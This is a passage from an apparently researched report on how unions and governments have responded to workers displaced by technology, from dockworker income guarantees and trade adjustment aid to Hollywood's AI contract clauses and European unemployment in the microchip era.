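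To qualify, a dockworker normally needed 700 paid hours in an earlier year. By 1970 the guarantee was 1,800 hours in Philadelphia and Baltimore and 1,700 in Hampton Roads, Virginia. Boston's guarantee matched New York's 2,080 hours but excluded anyone hired after 1 October 1968.

In the 1960s many forecasters worried about what people would do with themselves if they were paid not to work. Brooklyn's senior dockworkers were among the few who actually were. DiFazio's *Working Class Community of Informal Resistance* (1981) examines how they kept up a working-class community after they were separated from the workplace. They were middle-aged men with long friendships and a union, however, so their experience is weak evidence about young people who have never had a job.

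The cost of guaranteed income became a problem as containers spread. In 1984 the guarantees were the main issue in several East Coast port strikes, and the Philadelphia employers won concessions on them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the East Coast dock strikes*. Port managers complained that they were paying people they no longer needed while competing with ports that had smaller guarantees or, as in Canada, none. Twelve shipping lines had left Boston since 1980, partly because of the guarantee, but also because larger ships called at fewer ports and trade was moving towards Asia. A port that lost ships had less cargo revenue to pay its idle workers.

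The guarantee faded slowly. The 2004–2010 contract between the New York Shipping Association and the union still included a fund for it, and described the beneficiaries as longshoremen whose work containerisation had eroded. The contract also called for cutting excess positions "by attrition, reassignment, or otherwise".

The longshoremen's income guarantee protected incomes far better than jobs. The port of New York and New Jersey employed 35,000 longshoremen in the 1950s and had only 3,568 registered dockworkers by 1995, according to the Waterfront Commission of New York Harbor's *Annual Report* for 1995–96. Those who remained received an average of $64,294 that year, including any guarantee payments. Containers would probably have eliminated most of the lost jobs even without a guarantee, but young men who might once have followed their fathers onto the docks got no compensation.

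### New York's newspaper printers

The printers who set type for New York's newspapers had a virtual veto over new machinery. Even their foremen belonged to the union, Local 6 of the International Typographical Union. In December 1962 the printers struck over pay and automation, and the city went without its main newspapers for 114 days. The settlement allowed only limited use of automatic typesetting. By 1967 four of the city's seven main dailies had closed or merged out of existence, partly because of the strike.

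In 1974 the printers' leader, Bertram Powers, finally gave up the union's veto over automation in exchange for lifetime jobs for about 1,800 printers. The *Times* and the *Daily News* could then automate their composing rooms completely, and the *Times* set its last page in metal type in July 1978. Some printers retrained to paste up pages, others took money to retire early, and the papers hired almost nobody to replace them. The printers' international union, founded in 1852, merged into the Communications Workers of America at the end of 1986.

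A lifetime guarantee also depends on the employer surviving. The *Daily News* went bankrupt in 1991, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let it reject its contract with the printers so that a buyer could take over the paper. Printers at the *Times*, which stayed profitable, had made the same bargain and fared better.

### The railway firemen

Firemen shovelled coal on steam locomotives. Diesel engines burned no coal, but under a 1937 agreement most of them still carried a fireman, whom the union defended as a second lookout. In 1959 the railways set out to remove firemen from freight trains and from the engines that moved wagons around rail yards. A presidential commission supported the railways in 1962, but the union still refused to agree.

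On 28 August 1963, hours before a national rail strike was due to begin, Congress banned it and sent the dispute to binding arbitration, which it had never done in peacetime. That November the arbitrators let the railways abolish 90 percent of firemen's posts in freight and yard service. About 18,000 posts disappeared in the two years the ruling was in force. In 1972 the union agreed to phase out most of the rest by attrition, and the fireman's post became a training position for future engineers.

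The railways could dismiss firemen with less than two years' service, with severance pay, but those with ten years or more mostly kept their right to work as firemen. Senior firemen got roughly the same protection as a dockworker in 1960, which lasted until they left. But the firemen had no fund and no share of the savings, and junior men lost their jobs immediately.

The firemen's union was large and could stop the country's freight, so weakness does not explain the result. Part of the explanation is that the railways could run diesel trains without firemen, whereas the ports still needed longshoremen to work the new equipment. The firemen could offer only a promise not to strike, and Congress barred them from striking. The union had also spent years defending the posts instead of saying what compensation it would accept for giving them up.

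Presidents used court injunctions to suspend Atlantic dock strikes in 1956, 1959, 1962, 1964 and 1968, usually for 80 days. In February 1972 Congress passed a law imposing arbitration on the West Coast dock strike, although the two sides had settled by then. In each dispute the federal government was mainly trying to keep cargo moving, and it left the union and the employers, or arbitrators, to decide what displaced workers should get.

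### Hollywood's AI clauses since 2023

Hollywood's writers and actors were among the first large groups of American workers to strike over generative AI. The writers stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that ran until 1 May 2026. Under the contract, AI could not count as a writer and its text could not count as source material, so a studio that gave a writer a machine-made draft to fix had to pay for a screenplay rather than a cheaper rewrite. Studios also had to tell writers when material came from AI, and could not require them to use AI.

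Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees. The contract left open whether studios could train AI on scripts they own, and the union reserved the right to object. In December 2024 the union accused the studios of doing nothing while technology companies trained models on its members' work. Disney and Universal sued the image-generation company Midjourney for copyright infringement in June 2025.

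The contract also set a minimum number of writers for most television series, rising from three to six with the number of episodes, much like the gang sizes once required on the docks. But a minimum per series doesn't protect jobs when studios make fewer series. The Writers Guild of America West counted 1,819 television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season, 42 percent fewer than the season before. The strikes and a cut in spending on streaming shows explain most of the drop, and there is little sign that AI caused it.

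The actors struck for 118 days, and their contract ran until 30 June 2026. Studios had to get a performer's consent, based on a reasonably specific description of the use, before making or using a digital copy of the performer. If a studio made the copy during a production, it also had to pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. The contract did not ban fully synthetic performers, but a studio that wanted to use one in a human role had to notify the union and bargain over it. In September 2025, when the makers of a computer-generated actress called Tilly Norwood said that talent agents were interested in her, the union reminded producers of this duty.

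Video game performers had a separate contract and struck from July 2024 until June 2025, mainly over AI. During the strike, their union filed a labour complaint against a subsidiary of Epic Games for using AI to voice Darth Vader in the game *Fortnite*. The family of James Earl Jones, who had voiced the character, had approved the use, but the union objected that the company had not bargained over replacing living actors' work.

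Unlike the dockworkers' and printers' bargains, these terms cover newcomers as fully as veterans and guarantee nobody a job or an income. They mainly keep studios from using AI to get around union pay rates. That protection is valuable as long as studios still want human writers and actors, and much less valuable if they stop.

### The East Coast ports since 2025

East Coast dockworkers struck for three days in October 2024 and settled in January 2025. Nearly 99 percent of those voting approved the contract, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). It runs until 30 September 2030 and raises top pay by 62 percent over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour.

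The *Master Contract* published by USMX, the employers' alliance, forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". It also bans remote operation of the large cranes that lift containers off ships. Operators may remotely run the cranes that stack containers on land, provided a union member controls the movement of cargo. Stacking cranes already in use keep their existing staffing. New ones need at least one operator each whenever ships and trucks are being served at the same time, whereas in yards elsewhere one person often oversees several.

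For other technology that affects jobs, the employer and the local union have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days to settle the dispute. Within another 30 days it goes to an arbitrator, who must rule within 30 days of the end of the hearing. The union can therefore delay the technology for about seven months, plus the length of the hearing, but it has no permanent veto. An operator that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day into the local container royalty fund. If the operator refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

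Employers also gained from the deal, despite the ban. Fortune (2025) reported that it would give ports more leeway to modernise, and the contract explicitly lets them pack containers more densely with the new cranes. The union got protection for the whole workforce until 2030, but not the career-long guarantee that West Coast clerks won in 2002. After 2030 it will have to bargain for the ban again.

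Newcomers again get worse terms, although this time the contract covers them. A worker who started in October 2024 earned $27 an hour when the top rate was $45, and one who starts in October 2029 will earn $30 when the top rate is $63. New workers reach the top rate after four years if they are credited with at least 800 hours in each year.

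## Retraining, trade adjustment aid and disability benefits in the United States

Most people who lose a job to a machine have no contract like the dockworkers'. Since 1962 the federal government has mainly offered them adjustment assistance, which tries to move people into other jobs without regulating machines or working hours. Many have gone onto disability insurance instead, which Congress did not design for displaced workers.

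### The retraining law of 1962

In the 1950s, unemployed people could lose their benefits by taking a training course, because most states paid only people who were available for work and did not count trainees as available. Pennsylvania began training unemployed people in 1952 and taught 28,000 of them in 1958. Several states copied the idea, but only Michigan and the District of Columbia let trainees keep their benefits, according to Kremen's *MDTA*, a Labor Department history.

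In May 1961 President Kennedy proposed the Manpower Development and Training Act, a national program to train people who had lost their jobs to automation and other economic changes. Trainees would receive an allowance for up to 52 weeks. Liberals saw the program as a way to help unemployed people earn a living again, and conservatives saw it as a way to shorten benefit rolls and make the workforce more productive. The AFL-CIO, the national union federation, was lukewarm because it thought the economy mainly needed more spending.

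Congress argued mostly about who would run the classes. The American Vocational Association, a lobby for vocational education, offered 34 amendments. The Senate subcommittee accepted 20 of them, which moved control of the teaching from the Labor Department to the education authorities. The senators also dropped the money to help workers move to places with more jobs. The Senate passed the bill by 60 votes to 31 in August 1961, and the House passed it by 354 to 62 the following February. Kennedy signed it on 15 March 1962, two years before the Triple Revolution memorandum, so the memorandum's signers could already see how Congress preferred to respond to automation.

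As unemployment fell below 4 percent later in the decade, officials shifted the programme's focus from displaced workers to people who were not yet ready for a regular job, according to Mullin's *The Many Lives of Federal Job Training* (2022). Congress replaced the act in 1973 and has replaced its successors three times since. Federal spending on employment and training peaked at just over 0.4 percent of GDP in the 1970s, when much of it paid for public jobs, and was about 0.1 percent in the decade before 2022. In 2017 it came to $13.9 billion, or $2,112 for each unemployed person.

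Retraining also misses many people whom machines affect. Walter Buckingham, who ran a school of industrial management in Georgia, told Congress that a displaced worker is rarely fired: "He is the one who is not hired." Young men who never got work on the docks after containers arrived had lost no job, so no programme for displaced workers would have counted them.

### Aid for losses from imports

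Later in 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance, a more generous programme for a narrower group, workers who lost their jobs to imports. David McDonald, president of the steelworkers' union, had proposed in 1954 that the government help these workers, but the trade commission he sat on rejected the idea by 16 votes to 1. Kennedy took it up as a senator and then put it into the Trade Expansion Act, which let him negotiate lower tariffs. Combined with unemployment insurance, the programme could pay up to 75 percent of a worker's old wage for a year, and for another 26 weeks if the worker was in training. It also paid for relocation, which Congress had just declined to do for workers displaced by machines.

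For more than six years, no workers received trade adjustment aid. They had to show that imports resulting from a trade agreement were the major cause of their job loss, and the tariff commission rejected all 26 applications, according to *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), published by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a think tank. The first approvals came in November 1969. Congress loosened this requirement in 1974, in a law that also made trade deals easier to pass, and the government certified 1.3 million workers as eligible between 1975 and 1981.

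The number of workers approved for trade adjustment aid depended heavily on who was in power. The government approved nearly 700,000 workers in 1980, but President Reagan persuaded Congress to cut the payments in 1981, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent to below 15. Congress widened the programme in 2002 and again in 2009, when it admitted service workers for the first time. About 280,000 people qualified in fiscal year 2010, partly because of the recession.

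Congress had usually renewed the programme as part of a trade bill, but by 2022 the two parties could no longer agree on trade. The programme's authority ran out, and the U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to accept new petitions since 1 July 2022. Certified workers who had lost their jobs by then may still claim benefits. A bill that Senator John Fetterman's office announced in April 2025 would restore the programme through 2031, and 29 House Democrats introduced another in March 2026, according to the bill tracker LegiScan. Neither bill has become law.

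### Why losses to machines did not qualify

Congress had to vote for lower tariffs, and trade adjustment aid for people harmed by imports made that vote easier. One of the programme's goals, according to *Trade Adjustment Assistance Under the U.S. Trade Act of 1974* (1980), was to "bleed political pressure for protectionism". Companies can install machines without a vote in Congress, so the government had no similar reason to pay the workers those machines displaced. Because the government sets tariffs, it is also easier to argue that it owes something to the people harmed by its decisions on them.

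Proving that automation caused a job loss is also harder than proving that imports did. An official can compare a factory's falling sales with rising imports. But a factory that automates may be selling more than ever, and one that is losing sales to imports may automate to survive.

Senators Gary Peters, Joe Donnelly and Kirsten Gillibrand tried to extend the programme anyway. The AFL-CIO and the car workers' and steelworkers' unions supported their 2018 bill, according to Peters's office. A later version, the *TAA for Automation Act of 2019*, defined automation as "using technology to produce a good or service previously produced by human work". Workers could qualify if their firm had replaced them with automated methods, or if its sales or output had fallen because of growing automation in the making of similar products. In both cases automation had to have "contributed importantly" to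 the layoff.

The definition was wide enough to cover a supermarket's self-service checkout, and the Labor Department would have had two years to write rules for applying it. The Senate Finance Committee received the bill on 12 December 2019 and took no action on it. The Century Foundation, a think tank, proposed a simpler test based on a Labor Department list of occupations that machines were replacing. In June 2026 *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft in the House, included only a study of a rapid adjustment programme for AI.

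The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 requires larger employers to give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs and plant closings, whether the cause is automation or imports. The notice gives workers time to look for another job, but the act does not prevent the layoff or require anything more of an employer that gives proper notice. Recent proposals would also require employers to report whether AI was the reason.

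### Did retraining work?

The Labor Department could not test Trade Adjustment Assistance by experiment because it had no right to refuse help to eligible workers. *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program* (Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues, 2012) compared participants in 26 randomly chosen states with similar people from the same areas who had also lost manufacturing jobs in 2005 and 2006 but were not eligible. The study followed both groups for four years.

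| | Participants | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Took education or training | 66% | 27% |
| Average weeks in training | 49 | 6 |
| Earned a credential | 51% | 21% |
| Weeks worked in the fourth year | 33 | 35 |

Participants trained about eight times as long as the comparison group, yet in the fourth year they earned about $3,300 less. Only 37 percent of those who had trained for an occupation were working in it. The gap in employment and earnings closed for younger participants but not for older ones. The evaluators estimated a net loss to society of $53,802 per participant, counting lost earnings and the cost of the services but not any benefit from freer trade. The conservative Heritage Foundation used the study to argue that Congress should let the programme expire.

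*Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (Hyman 2018) reached a much more favourable result by a different method. The Labor Department assigned each petition to an investigator, and some investigators approved far more petitions from the same industry than others did. Workers who had lost similar jobs could therefore have quite different chances of getting help. Hyman used these differences to compare the earnings of about 300,000 workers over ten years.

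Approved workers gave up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained but had earned about $50,000 more than the others after ten years. About a third of the gain came from higher wages and the rest from working more. The yearly advantage shrank, however, and had vanished by the tenth year, perhaps because the skills went out of date. The training cost about $10,000 a year and the extended benefits about $15,000. For a worker who used both for two years, the government would have spent

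2 × (10,000 + 15,000) = $50,000,

or about as much as the worker gained. Hyman estimated an annual return on the money of between 0 and 9.1 percent and thought the true figure was probably higher, because some approved workers never used the benefits.

The timing of the 2012 study explains part of the conflict. People who lost their jobs in 2005 or 2006 and then trained for two years returned to the labour market during the worst recession since the 1930s, while many in the comparison group had found work before it began. The follow-up also ended after four years, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Hyman found the largest gains early on. Selection may matter more. Schochet and colleagues matched people on age, past earnings and other recorded traits, but workers with poor job prospects, which the records don't capture, may be the most likely to spend a year in a classroom. Hyman's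 method largely avoids this problem, but it measures the effect only for cases that a strict investigator would have denied and a lenient one approved.

Earlier evaluations and research on other federal programmes are mostly consistent with the 2012 study. Mullin cites a 2016 survey by Burt Barnow and Jeffrey Smith, who found that training under the 1998 law raised the earnings of disadvantaged adults but appeared to leave displaced workers worse off. This may be because someone who has hardly worked gives up little by taking a course, while a displaced machinist gives up months of pay to start at the bottom of another trade. Most of the courses also amounted to much less than a year of schooling.

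A smaller part of the programme did better. From 2002, workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could get wage insurance:

payment = 0.5 × (old wage − new wage), up to $10,000 over two years.

A worker who went from $50,000 a year to $40,000 would receive $5,000 a year. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people just above and just below the age limit. They found that the insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the first two years and added $18,000 to earnings over four years, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. They also concluded that it paid for itself in tax revenue. The payments reward a quick return to work, whereas training delays it.

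### Disability insurance

Social Security Disability Insurance may be the largest programme for displaced workers, although eligibility does not depend on displacement. It pays a monthly benefit to people with a long work record whose health prevents them from working. It grew automatically, and Vickers and Ziebarth, citing the economists David Autor and Mark Duggan, count it among the most important responses to the long decline of factory employment.

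The growth was possible because whether a person can work depends on the jobs available as well as on health. A man of 55 with a bad back may keep a factory job he has done for thirty years, especially if his employer gives him the lighter tasks. If the factory closes, he may find no one else willing to hire him. Although his health has not changed, he now has a reason to apply for a benefit he could not have claimed while working, and a strong case for receiving it.

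Disability insurance doesn't depend on why someone lost their job, so it reaches people displaced by machines as easily as those displaced by imports. It lasts as long as the disability does, while Trade Adjustment Assistance ran out after two or three years. But it is a poor substitute for help with finding work. Applicants have to show that they can't work, and recipients lose the benefit if they earn more than a modest amount, so many never return to work. Several Western European governments moved older workers out of the labour force more deliberately, through disability and early retirement schemes.

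Disability insurance also keeps some displaced workers out of the unemployment rate, because people who have stopped looking for work do not count as unemployed. A town can lose a factory and, a few years later, have an ordinary unemployment rate and many people on disability benefits. Anyone who waits for rising unemployment to force a political response may therefore miss much of the displacement.

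### Jobs lost to Chinese imports

American manufacturing employment stayed around 18 million from 1965 until China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. Between 2000 and 2016, factories lost about 6 million jobs. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson estimate that competition from China eliminated as many as 2 million jobs. Economists have studied these losses more closely than those caused by machines, partly because import figures show which industries, and so which towns, were exposed to that competition.

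Trade Adjustment Assistance was meant to help workers who lost their jobs to import competition, but it reached few of them. From 2004 to 2006 it covered an average of about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year entered training. At 130,000 a year, it would have taken more than 15 years to cover 2 million people. Even among eligible workers, Schochet and colleagues found that only about half received a significant service.

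Autor, Dorn and Hanson followed workers through Social Security records and found that those exposed to Chinese competition had lower earnings for years afterwards. Hyman reports that these workers used disability insurance rather than trade adjustment aid to make up for the lost earnings, although Congress had designed trade adjustment aid for workers hurt by trade and created disability insurance for other reasons. A disability claim requires medical evidence, but the applicant does not need to belong to a certified group of workers or to train.

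Towns received even less aid than workers did. After the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), Congress set up a programme of loans and grants for places that lost jobs to Mexico and Canada. The programme took more than three years to start paying out and received less than $45 million in total. A fund for communities hurt by trade followed in 2009, but Congress had abolished it by 2012.

### Was it enough?

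In a 2017 column in Fox and Hounds Daily, a California politics site, a writer who had worked in job training since the early 1980s recalled that California officials had feared lasting high unemployment in the 1960s and the early 1980s, and had set up task forces on automation in the early 1990s, when the state's aerospace industry collapsed. By the columnist's account, machines or closures destroyed many jobs each time, but the economy created more. Training programmes also adapted, as when a San Francisco programme that taught typewriter and copier repair in 1982 soon switched to computers and telecommunications. On this view, a guaranteed income would have been an expensive remedy for lasting unemployment that never came, though the columnist admitted that the next wave might be different.

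This argument is largely right for the country as a whole. Congress never faced the general unemployment that would have tested the bigger forecasts, and a country with plenty of jobs doesn't need a shorter working week. But the new jobs went mostly to people other than those who had lost their jobs, and often in other places. A laid-off machine operator in Detroit can't take a robotics job in Pittsburgh without the skills for it and the money to move.

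In 1966, the chairman of the National Commission on Technology, Automation and Economic Progress wrote that Appalachia was "evidence of our failure to cope with" the collapse of coal-mining jobs. The commission wanted the government to expand its trial projects into a permanent program to help stranded families move. In 2001, the General Accounting Office studied six communities that had lost many jobs to imports and found that the aid available to them was still limited and short-term.

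Better help might have made a difference. Hyman found that in counties with high unemployment, workers approved for trade adjustment aid were about 20 percentage points more likely to move to another local labour market and 28 points more likely to change industries. Schochet and colleagues found hardly any effect on moving, but they averaged over all places, including those where people had less reason to leave.

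The political scientist Yotam Margalit found that in the 2004 election, voters turned against the governing party more sharply over jobs lost to foreign competition than over other job losses, especially where the government had refused more workers' applications for trade adjustment aid. Sung Eun Kim and Krzysztof Pelc found that counties with more successful applications asked for fewer tariffs. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You found that Donald Trump received a slightly smaller share of the 2016 vote where approval rates had been higher. These are correlations, and the last one is small, but they all suggest that aid somewhat reduced political discontent over job losses.

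Voters in the places that lost factories put pressure on Washington, much as the 1960s forecasters expected of displaced workers. They got tariffs, which Trump began to raise in 2018. In 2022 Congress allowed the trade adjustment aid programme, which was supposed to make tariffs unnecessary, to expire.

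## Microelectronics and unemployment in Western Europe, 1978 to 1990

In 1978 and 1979, British and French writers predicted that the microprocessor would destroy millions of jobs. Within about five years Western Europe had mass unemployment, and by the mid-1980s more than 3 million people were out of work in Britain and about 2.4 million in France. Most economists attribute this mainly to causes other than microelectronics, but governments still had to decide what to do for the unemployed, on a scale the US government never faced in the 1960s.

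### What the forecasters expected

On 31 March 1978 the BBC broadcast Goldwyn's *Now the Chips are Down* (1978), a documentary about driverless tractors, warehouses without staff and a machine that could read aloud to a blind man. In its listing, the BBC warned that chips would "cost millions of jobs" and asked why nobody was talking about it. In the studio, a union official, a company director and a researcher discussed how to share out the remaining jobs and wealth, and whether people should have shorter working lives.

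In 1979 Clive Jenkins and Barrie Sherman, the general secretary and research director of ASTMS, a union for scientific, technical and managerial staff, published *The Collapse of Work*. They argued that microelectronics mostly lets firms make the same things with fewer people and adds few new products, so employment must fall. Evidence from some factories already supported their argument. A telex machine that had taken 75 hours to assemble took 11 hours once electronics replaced its mechanical parts, according to Zeman's 1979 survey of the international debate, *The Impacts of Computer/Communications on Employment in Canada*. The cash register company NCR cut its manufacturing workforce from 37,000 to 18,000 between 1970 and 1975.

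Jenkins and Sherman went through the British economy industry by industry and expected the number of jobs to fall from 22.4 million in 1978 to 18.6 million in 1993 and 17.1 million in 2003. Shops and wholesalers would lose more than a million jobs, and banks and insurers nearly half a million. Unemployment would reach about 5 million if Britain adopted the new technology and 5.5 million if it refused, presumably because foreign competitors would then take the work. Zeman's introduction dates the 5 million to 1990, but the passage it comes from refers to the end of the century. *Busy doing nothing* (Hardcastle, 1979), a hostile review in a socialist magazine, also gives the end of the century.

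Zeman collected several other British forecasts, which look like this beside the actual unemployment rates:

| Forecaster | Predicted unemployment | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| University of Warwick | 10% by 1982 | about 11% |
| ASTMS discussion paper | 15% in 1985 | about 11% |
| Iann Barron and Ray Curnow | 10 to 16% by 1990 | about 7% |
| ASTMS discussion paper | 20% by 1991 | about 9% |
| Jenkins and Sherman | 5 million by about 2000 | about 1.6 million |

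The forecasts were most accurate in the early 1980s and became less accurate as microchips spread. Two other research groups, at Sussex and Cambridge, also expected millions of unemployed by 1990 but rejected technology as the cause. The Sussex group forecast 2.5 million if output grew by 3 percent a year and 4.8 million if it grew by 2.5 percent. Because half a point less growth nearly doubled the figure, the Sussex forecast depended more on economic policy than on technology.

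In *The Collapse of Work*, Jenkins and Sherman called for policies more than they predicted political responses. They wanted shorter hours, longer holidays and unemployment pay close to the average wage, and gave the country five years to change its attitude to work. The ASTMS paper suggested considering a minimum income for everyone. Neither text explained what would lead a government to adopt these measures.

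### The Nora and Minc report

Simon Nora and Alain Minc, two senior French officials, had a theory of what would force the government to act. President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing had commissioned their 1978 report. Its English edition, *The Computerization of Society* (Nora and Minc 1980), estimated that new computer systems could cut the staff banks needed by up to 30 percent over ten years, and the staff insurers needed by about as much.

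Zeman, like many readers, took this to mean that 30 percent of employees would be redundant. Nora and Minc had written that banks need not dismiss anyone, because the 30 percent referred to extra people whom they would otherwise have had to hire. Suppose that a bank's growing business would have required 43 percent more staff after ten years. A 30 percent saving would leave it with

1.43 × 0.7 ≈ 1.0

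times its original staff. That is roughly what happened, since French banks employed about as many people at the end of the 1980s as at the beginning. This slowdown in hiring still mattered, because Nora and Minc expected the number of people who wanted work to keep growing for another ten years and pointed out that services had absorbed most newcomers since the war.

Two critics, Carré and La Moigne, applied the 30 percent job loss to all 12 million service jobs they expected France to have by 1985. This gave about 4 million more unemployed, or 5.4 million in all, and they concluded that the figure could not be right. The national statistics institute's most pessimistic projection was 2.7 million, which was much closer to the outcome.

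Nora and Minc argued that France had to computerise anyway, because it could not pay for its imports unless its industry kept up with foreign competitors. But better exports would not bring full employment, and, they wrote, "Society would not tolerate excessive unemployment." They proposed what they called new growth, in which export industries would become as productive as possible and the gains would pay for more jobs in education, health, transport and other services that face little foreign competition. They warned that if the country moved too far towards these services, imports would outrun exports and stop the growth.

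After François Mitterrand became president of France in 1981, his government hired tens of thousands of public employees and raised benefits while other countries were in recession. The trade deficit grew, France devalued the franc three times, and in 1983 the government turned to austerity. Unemployment reached about 10 percent later in the decade and stayed near that level for most of the 1990s. Voters punished governments for the high unemployment, but French society tolerated it.

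### Why unemployment rose

British unemployment rose from about 1.4 million in 1979 to more than 3 million. The Thatcher government, elected in 1979, raised interest rates to 17 percent to bring down inflation. North Sea oil also pushed up the pound, which made British exports expensive. Manufacturing lost more than 1.5 million jobs in four years. History & Policy (2010), a website where historians write about public policy, attributes the slump to a major recession that monetarist policies made worse.

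In the Netherlands, registered unemployment rose from about 210,000 in 1979 to more than 800,000 in 1984. Dutch economists mostly blame the world recession and high labour costs, which had risen faster than productivity in the 1970s while natural gas exports kept the guilder strong.

Economists disagree more about why European unemployment stayed high after the recession ended. Olivier Blanchard and Lawrence Summers argued in 1986 that unions and employers set wages to suit people who still had jobs, so the unemployed had little influence on pay. Richard Layard and Stephen Nickell stressed that people who are out of work for years lose touch with employers, especially where benefits last indefinitely. Neither explanation depends on microelectronics.

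The best contemporary evidence on technology's effect comes from a survey of 1,200 factories by the Policy Studies Institute, a British research body. The institute attributed only 5 percent of the manufacturing jobs lost since 1981 to new technology, or 15,000 to 20,000 a year, according to The Press' *Technology accepted by British, says survey* (1985). This implies a total loss of 300,000 to 400,000 manufacturing jobs a year. The survey missed factories that had closed because a rival automated first, and it did not cover offices, where forecasters expected the worst job losses. But the number of British jobs in finance and business services rose by more than half in the 1980s, and unemployment fell quickly after 1986, as computers were spreading through offices.

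The largest losses came in industries the forecasters thought fairly safe. Jenkins and Sherman expected mining and quarrying to shrink from 342,000 jobs to 280,000 by 1993. By 1990 the state coal industry had cut its workforce from more than 200,000 to about 60,000, mostly by closing pits that lost money.

### Subsidies for the chip

Prime Minister James Callaghan responded within months of the BBC programme. In June 1978 he told the Central Policy Review Staff, a government think tank, to lead the work on the social effects of microelectronics, according to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament. That November a minister told the House of Commons that a working group was trying to find out whether anyone had made a reliable assessment of the technology (Hansard, 1978).

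The British government began funding microelectronics before it was clear how the technology would affect jobs. Hansard records £70 million to help firms make chips, £55 million to help firms use them, and about £50 million for INMOS, a new state-backed chip maker. Of the £55 million, £10 million was for publicity and training courses (Hansard, February 1979). The government started a Microelectronics Education Programme for schools in 1980.

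Harman, a Marxist writer, objected in 1979 that the government was paying firms "to introduce machines that will destroy jobs!" Ministers feared that foreign factories would take the jobs if British ones did not automate, and Jenkins and Sherman agreed. Others thought that the country had too few trained people and that unemployment from chips was a "non-problem", in the words of Computer Weekly's *Cashing in on the Chips* (1979). People on both sides of this argument supported the policy, and Hansard (1980) records that the Thatcher government was still funding both industrial schemes that July.

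The French government also adopted the technology but not most of the social programme. According to Cronin's *Telematics and retribalisation* (1987), Nora and Minc's report in effect became a blueprint for rebuilding the country's communications networks.

### Technology agreements

The Trades Union Congress (TUC), which represents most British unions, rejected the view that microchips must lead to any particular level of unemployment. In 1979 it told its member unions to negotiate technology agreements, under which an employer could not introduce major new equipment until the union had agreed to the terms. The TUC wanted guarantees of full job security, retraining without loss of pay, a fair share of the benefits and shorter hours where possible.

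*Trade Unions, Redundancies and New Technology Agreements* (Maree, 1984) describes 225 such agreements that the Labour Research Department, a body close to the unions, had collected by 1982. Only eight covered manual work such as machining and assembly. Over half contained a promise about jobs: 26 percent ruled out compulsory redundancies, 22 percent ruled out all redundancies, and 8 percent ruled out any loss of jobs. An employer who had ruled out only compulsory redundancies could still shrink the workforce by not replacing people who left, as the American dockworkers' and printers' employers did. About a third of the workplaces surveyed had lost jobs through new technology, and few workers had gained higher pay or shorter hours.

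Unions signed only about two hundred agreements, in a country where they bargained in many thousands of workplaces. Most unions treated them as ordinary productivity deals, according to *New Technology, the Economy and the Unions in Britain* (1982), and only a few white-collar unions used them to bargain over anything more. According to Bratton and Waddington, whose analysis Maree summarises, a deeper weakness was that unions bargained at the plant, while large companies decided on investment at headquarters and could build the next plant abroad.

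Unions also had little to bargain with. The American dockworkers could demand concessions for allowing containers because they had shown that they could stop them. In the Policy Studies Institute's survey, only 7 percent of the 776 workplaces that had brought in new technology reported opposition from unions or the shop floor as a main obstacle, while 45 percent reported a lack of qualified staff. Unions in Norway and Sweden had a stronger position. A Swedish law of 1977 required employers to open negotiations before making any important change at work, and Norway's unions and employers had a national agreement on computer systems. ASTMS wanted a similar legal duty in Britain.

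### The Thatcher government's labour laws

Between 1980 and 1990 the British Parliament passed a series of acts that restricted picketing, made unions liable for damages when they called unlawful strikes, required a secret ballot before a strike, and ended the closed shop, under which only union members could hold certain jobs. The government thought strong unions had priced people out of work and preserved inefficient working methods, so it saw weaker unions as part of the cure for unemployment.

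London's newspaper printers were the closest equivalent to the New York printers who had won lifetime jobs in 1974. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's company moved its four national papers to a computerised plant at Wapping in east London, which it had prepared in secret. About 5,500 workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them. Courts seized the funds of one of their unions because it had broken new laws on picketing and sympathy action. The unions gave up after a year, and the printers received redundancy money but did not get their jobs back.

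The laws mattered at Wapping, but high unemployment probably did more to weaken unions elsewhere. *Bargaining into the 1990s*, written at the end of the 1980s, called unemployment the major influence on bargaining in that decade. It predicted that the laws would have little lasting effect and that union membership would hold steady, but membership kept falling through the 1990s, even when unemployment fell. A later article, *British trade unionism in the 1980s reassessed* (2023), also attributes the weakening of unions more to economic change than to the laws. It points out that strikes became more frequent relative to the number of unionised workplaces during the brief boom of the late 1980s.

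### Early retirement

On the continent, governments and unions mainly tried to reduce the number of people who wanted work. German unions and the French government cut weekly hours, which had little effect on jobs. They and the Dutch also moved far more older people out of work altogether.

From 1972, French workers who lost their jobs at 60 or over could draw about 70 percent of their old pay, and from 1977 those who resigned could draw it too. In 1982 the government signed contracts with firms that let staff retire at 55 if the firm hired someone else. In 1983 it lowered the normal pension age from 65 to 60. At the peak, about 700,000 people in France were on early retirement schemes. Dutch unions and employers agreed on similar schemes from the mid-1970s and paid for them through a levy on wages. West Germany subsidised retirement at 58 between 1984 and 1988.

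Britain's Job Release Scheme paid a weekly allowance to people close to pension age if their employer took on someone from the unemployment register. It covered about 90,000 people at its peak. In 1983 the government also stopped requiring most men over 60 on benefits to register as unemployed, which removed more than 100,000 people from the official count, though they were still out of work.

According to OECD figures, the share of men aged 55 to 64 who were in work or looking for it fell between 1980 and 1990 from about 82 to 68 percent in Britain, 69 to 46 percent in France, and 63 to 46 percent in the Netherlands. Many of the men who left work were glad to do so. Early retirement schemes were based on the assumption that an older worker who left would make room for a younger one, and this happened where a contract required it. Jonathan Gruber and David Wise later led a comparison of twelve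 countries and found no sign that early retirement raised youth employment overall.

### Disability benefits in Britain

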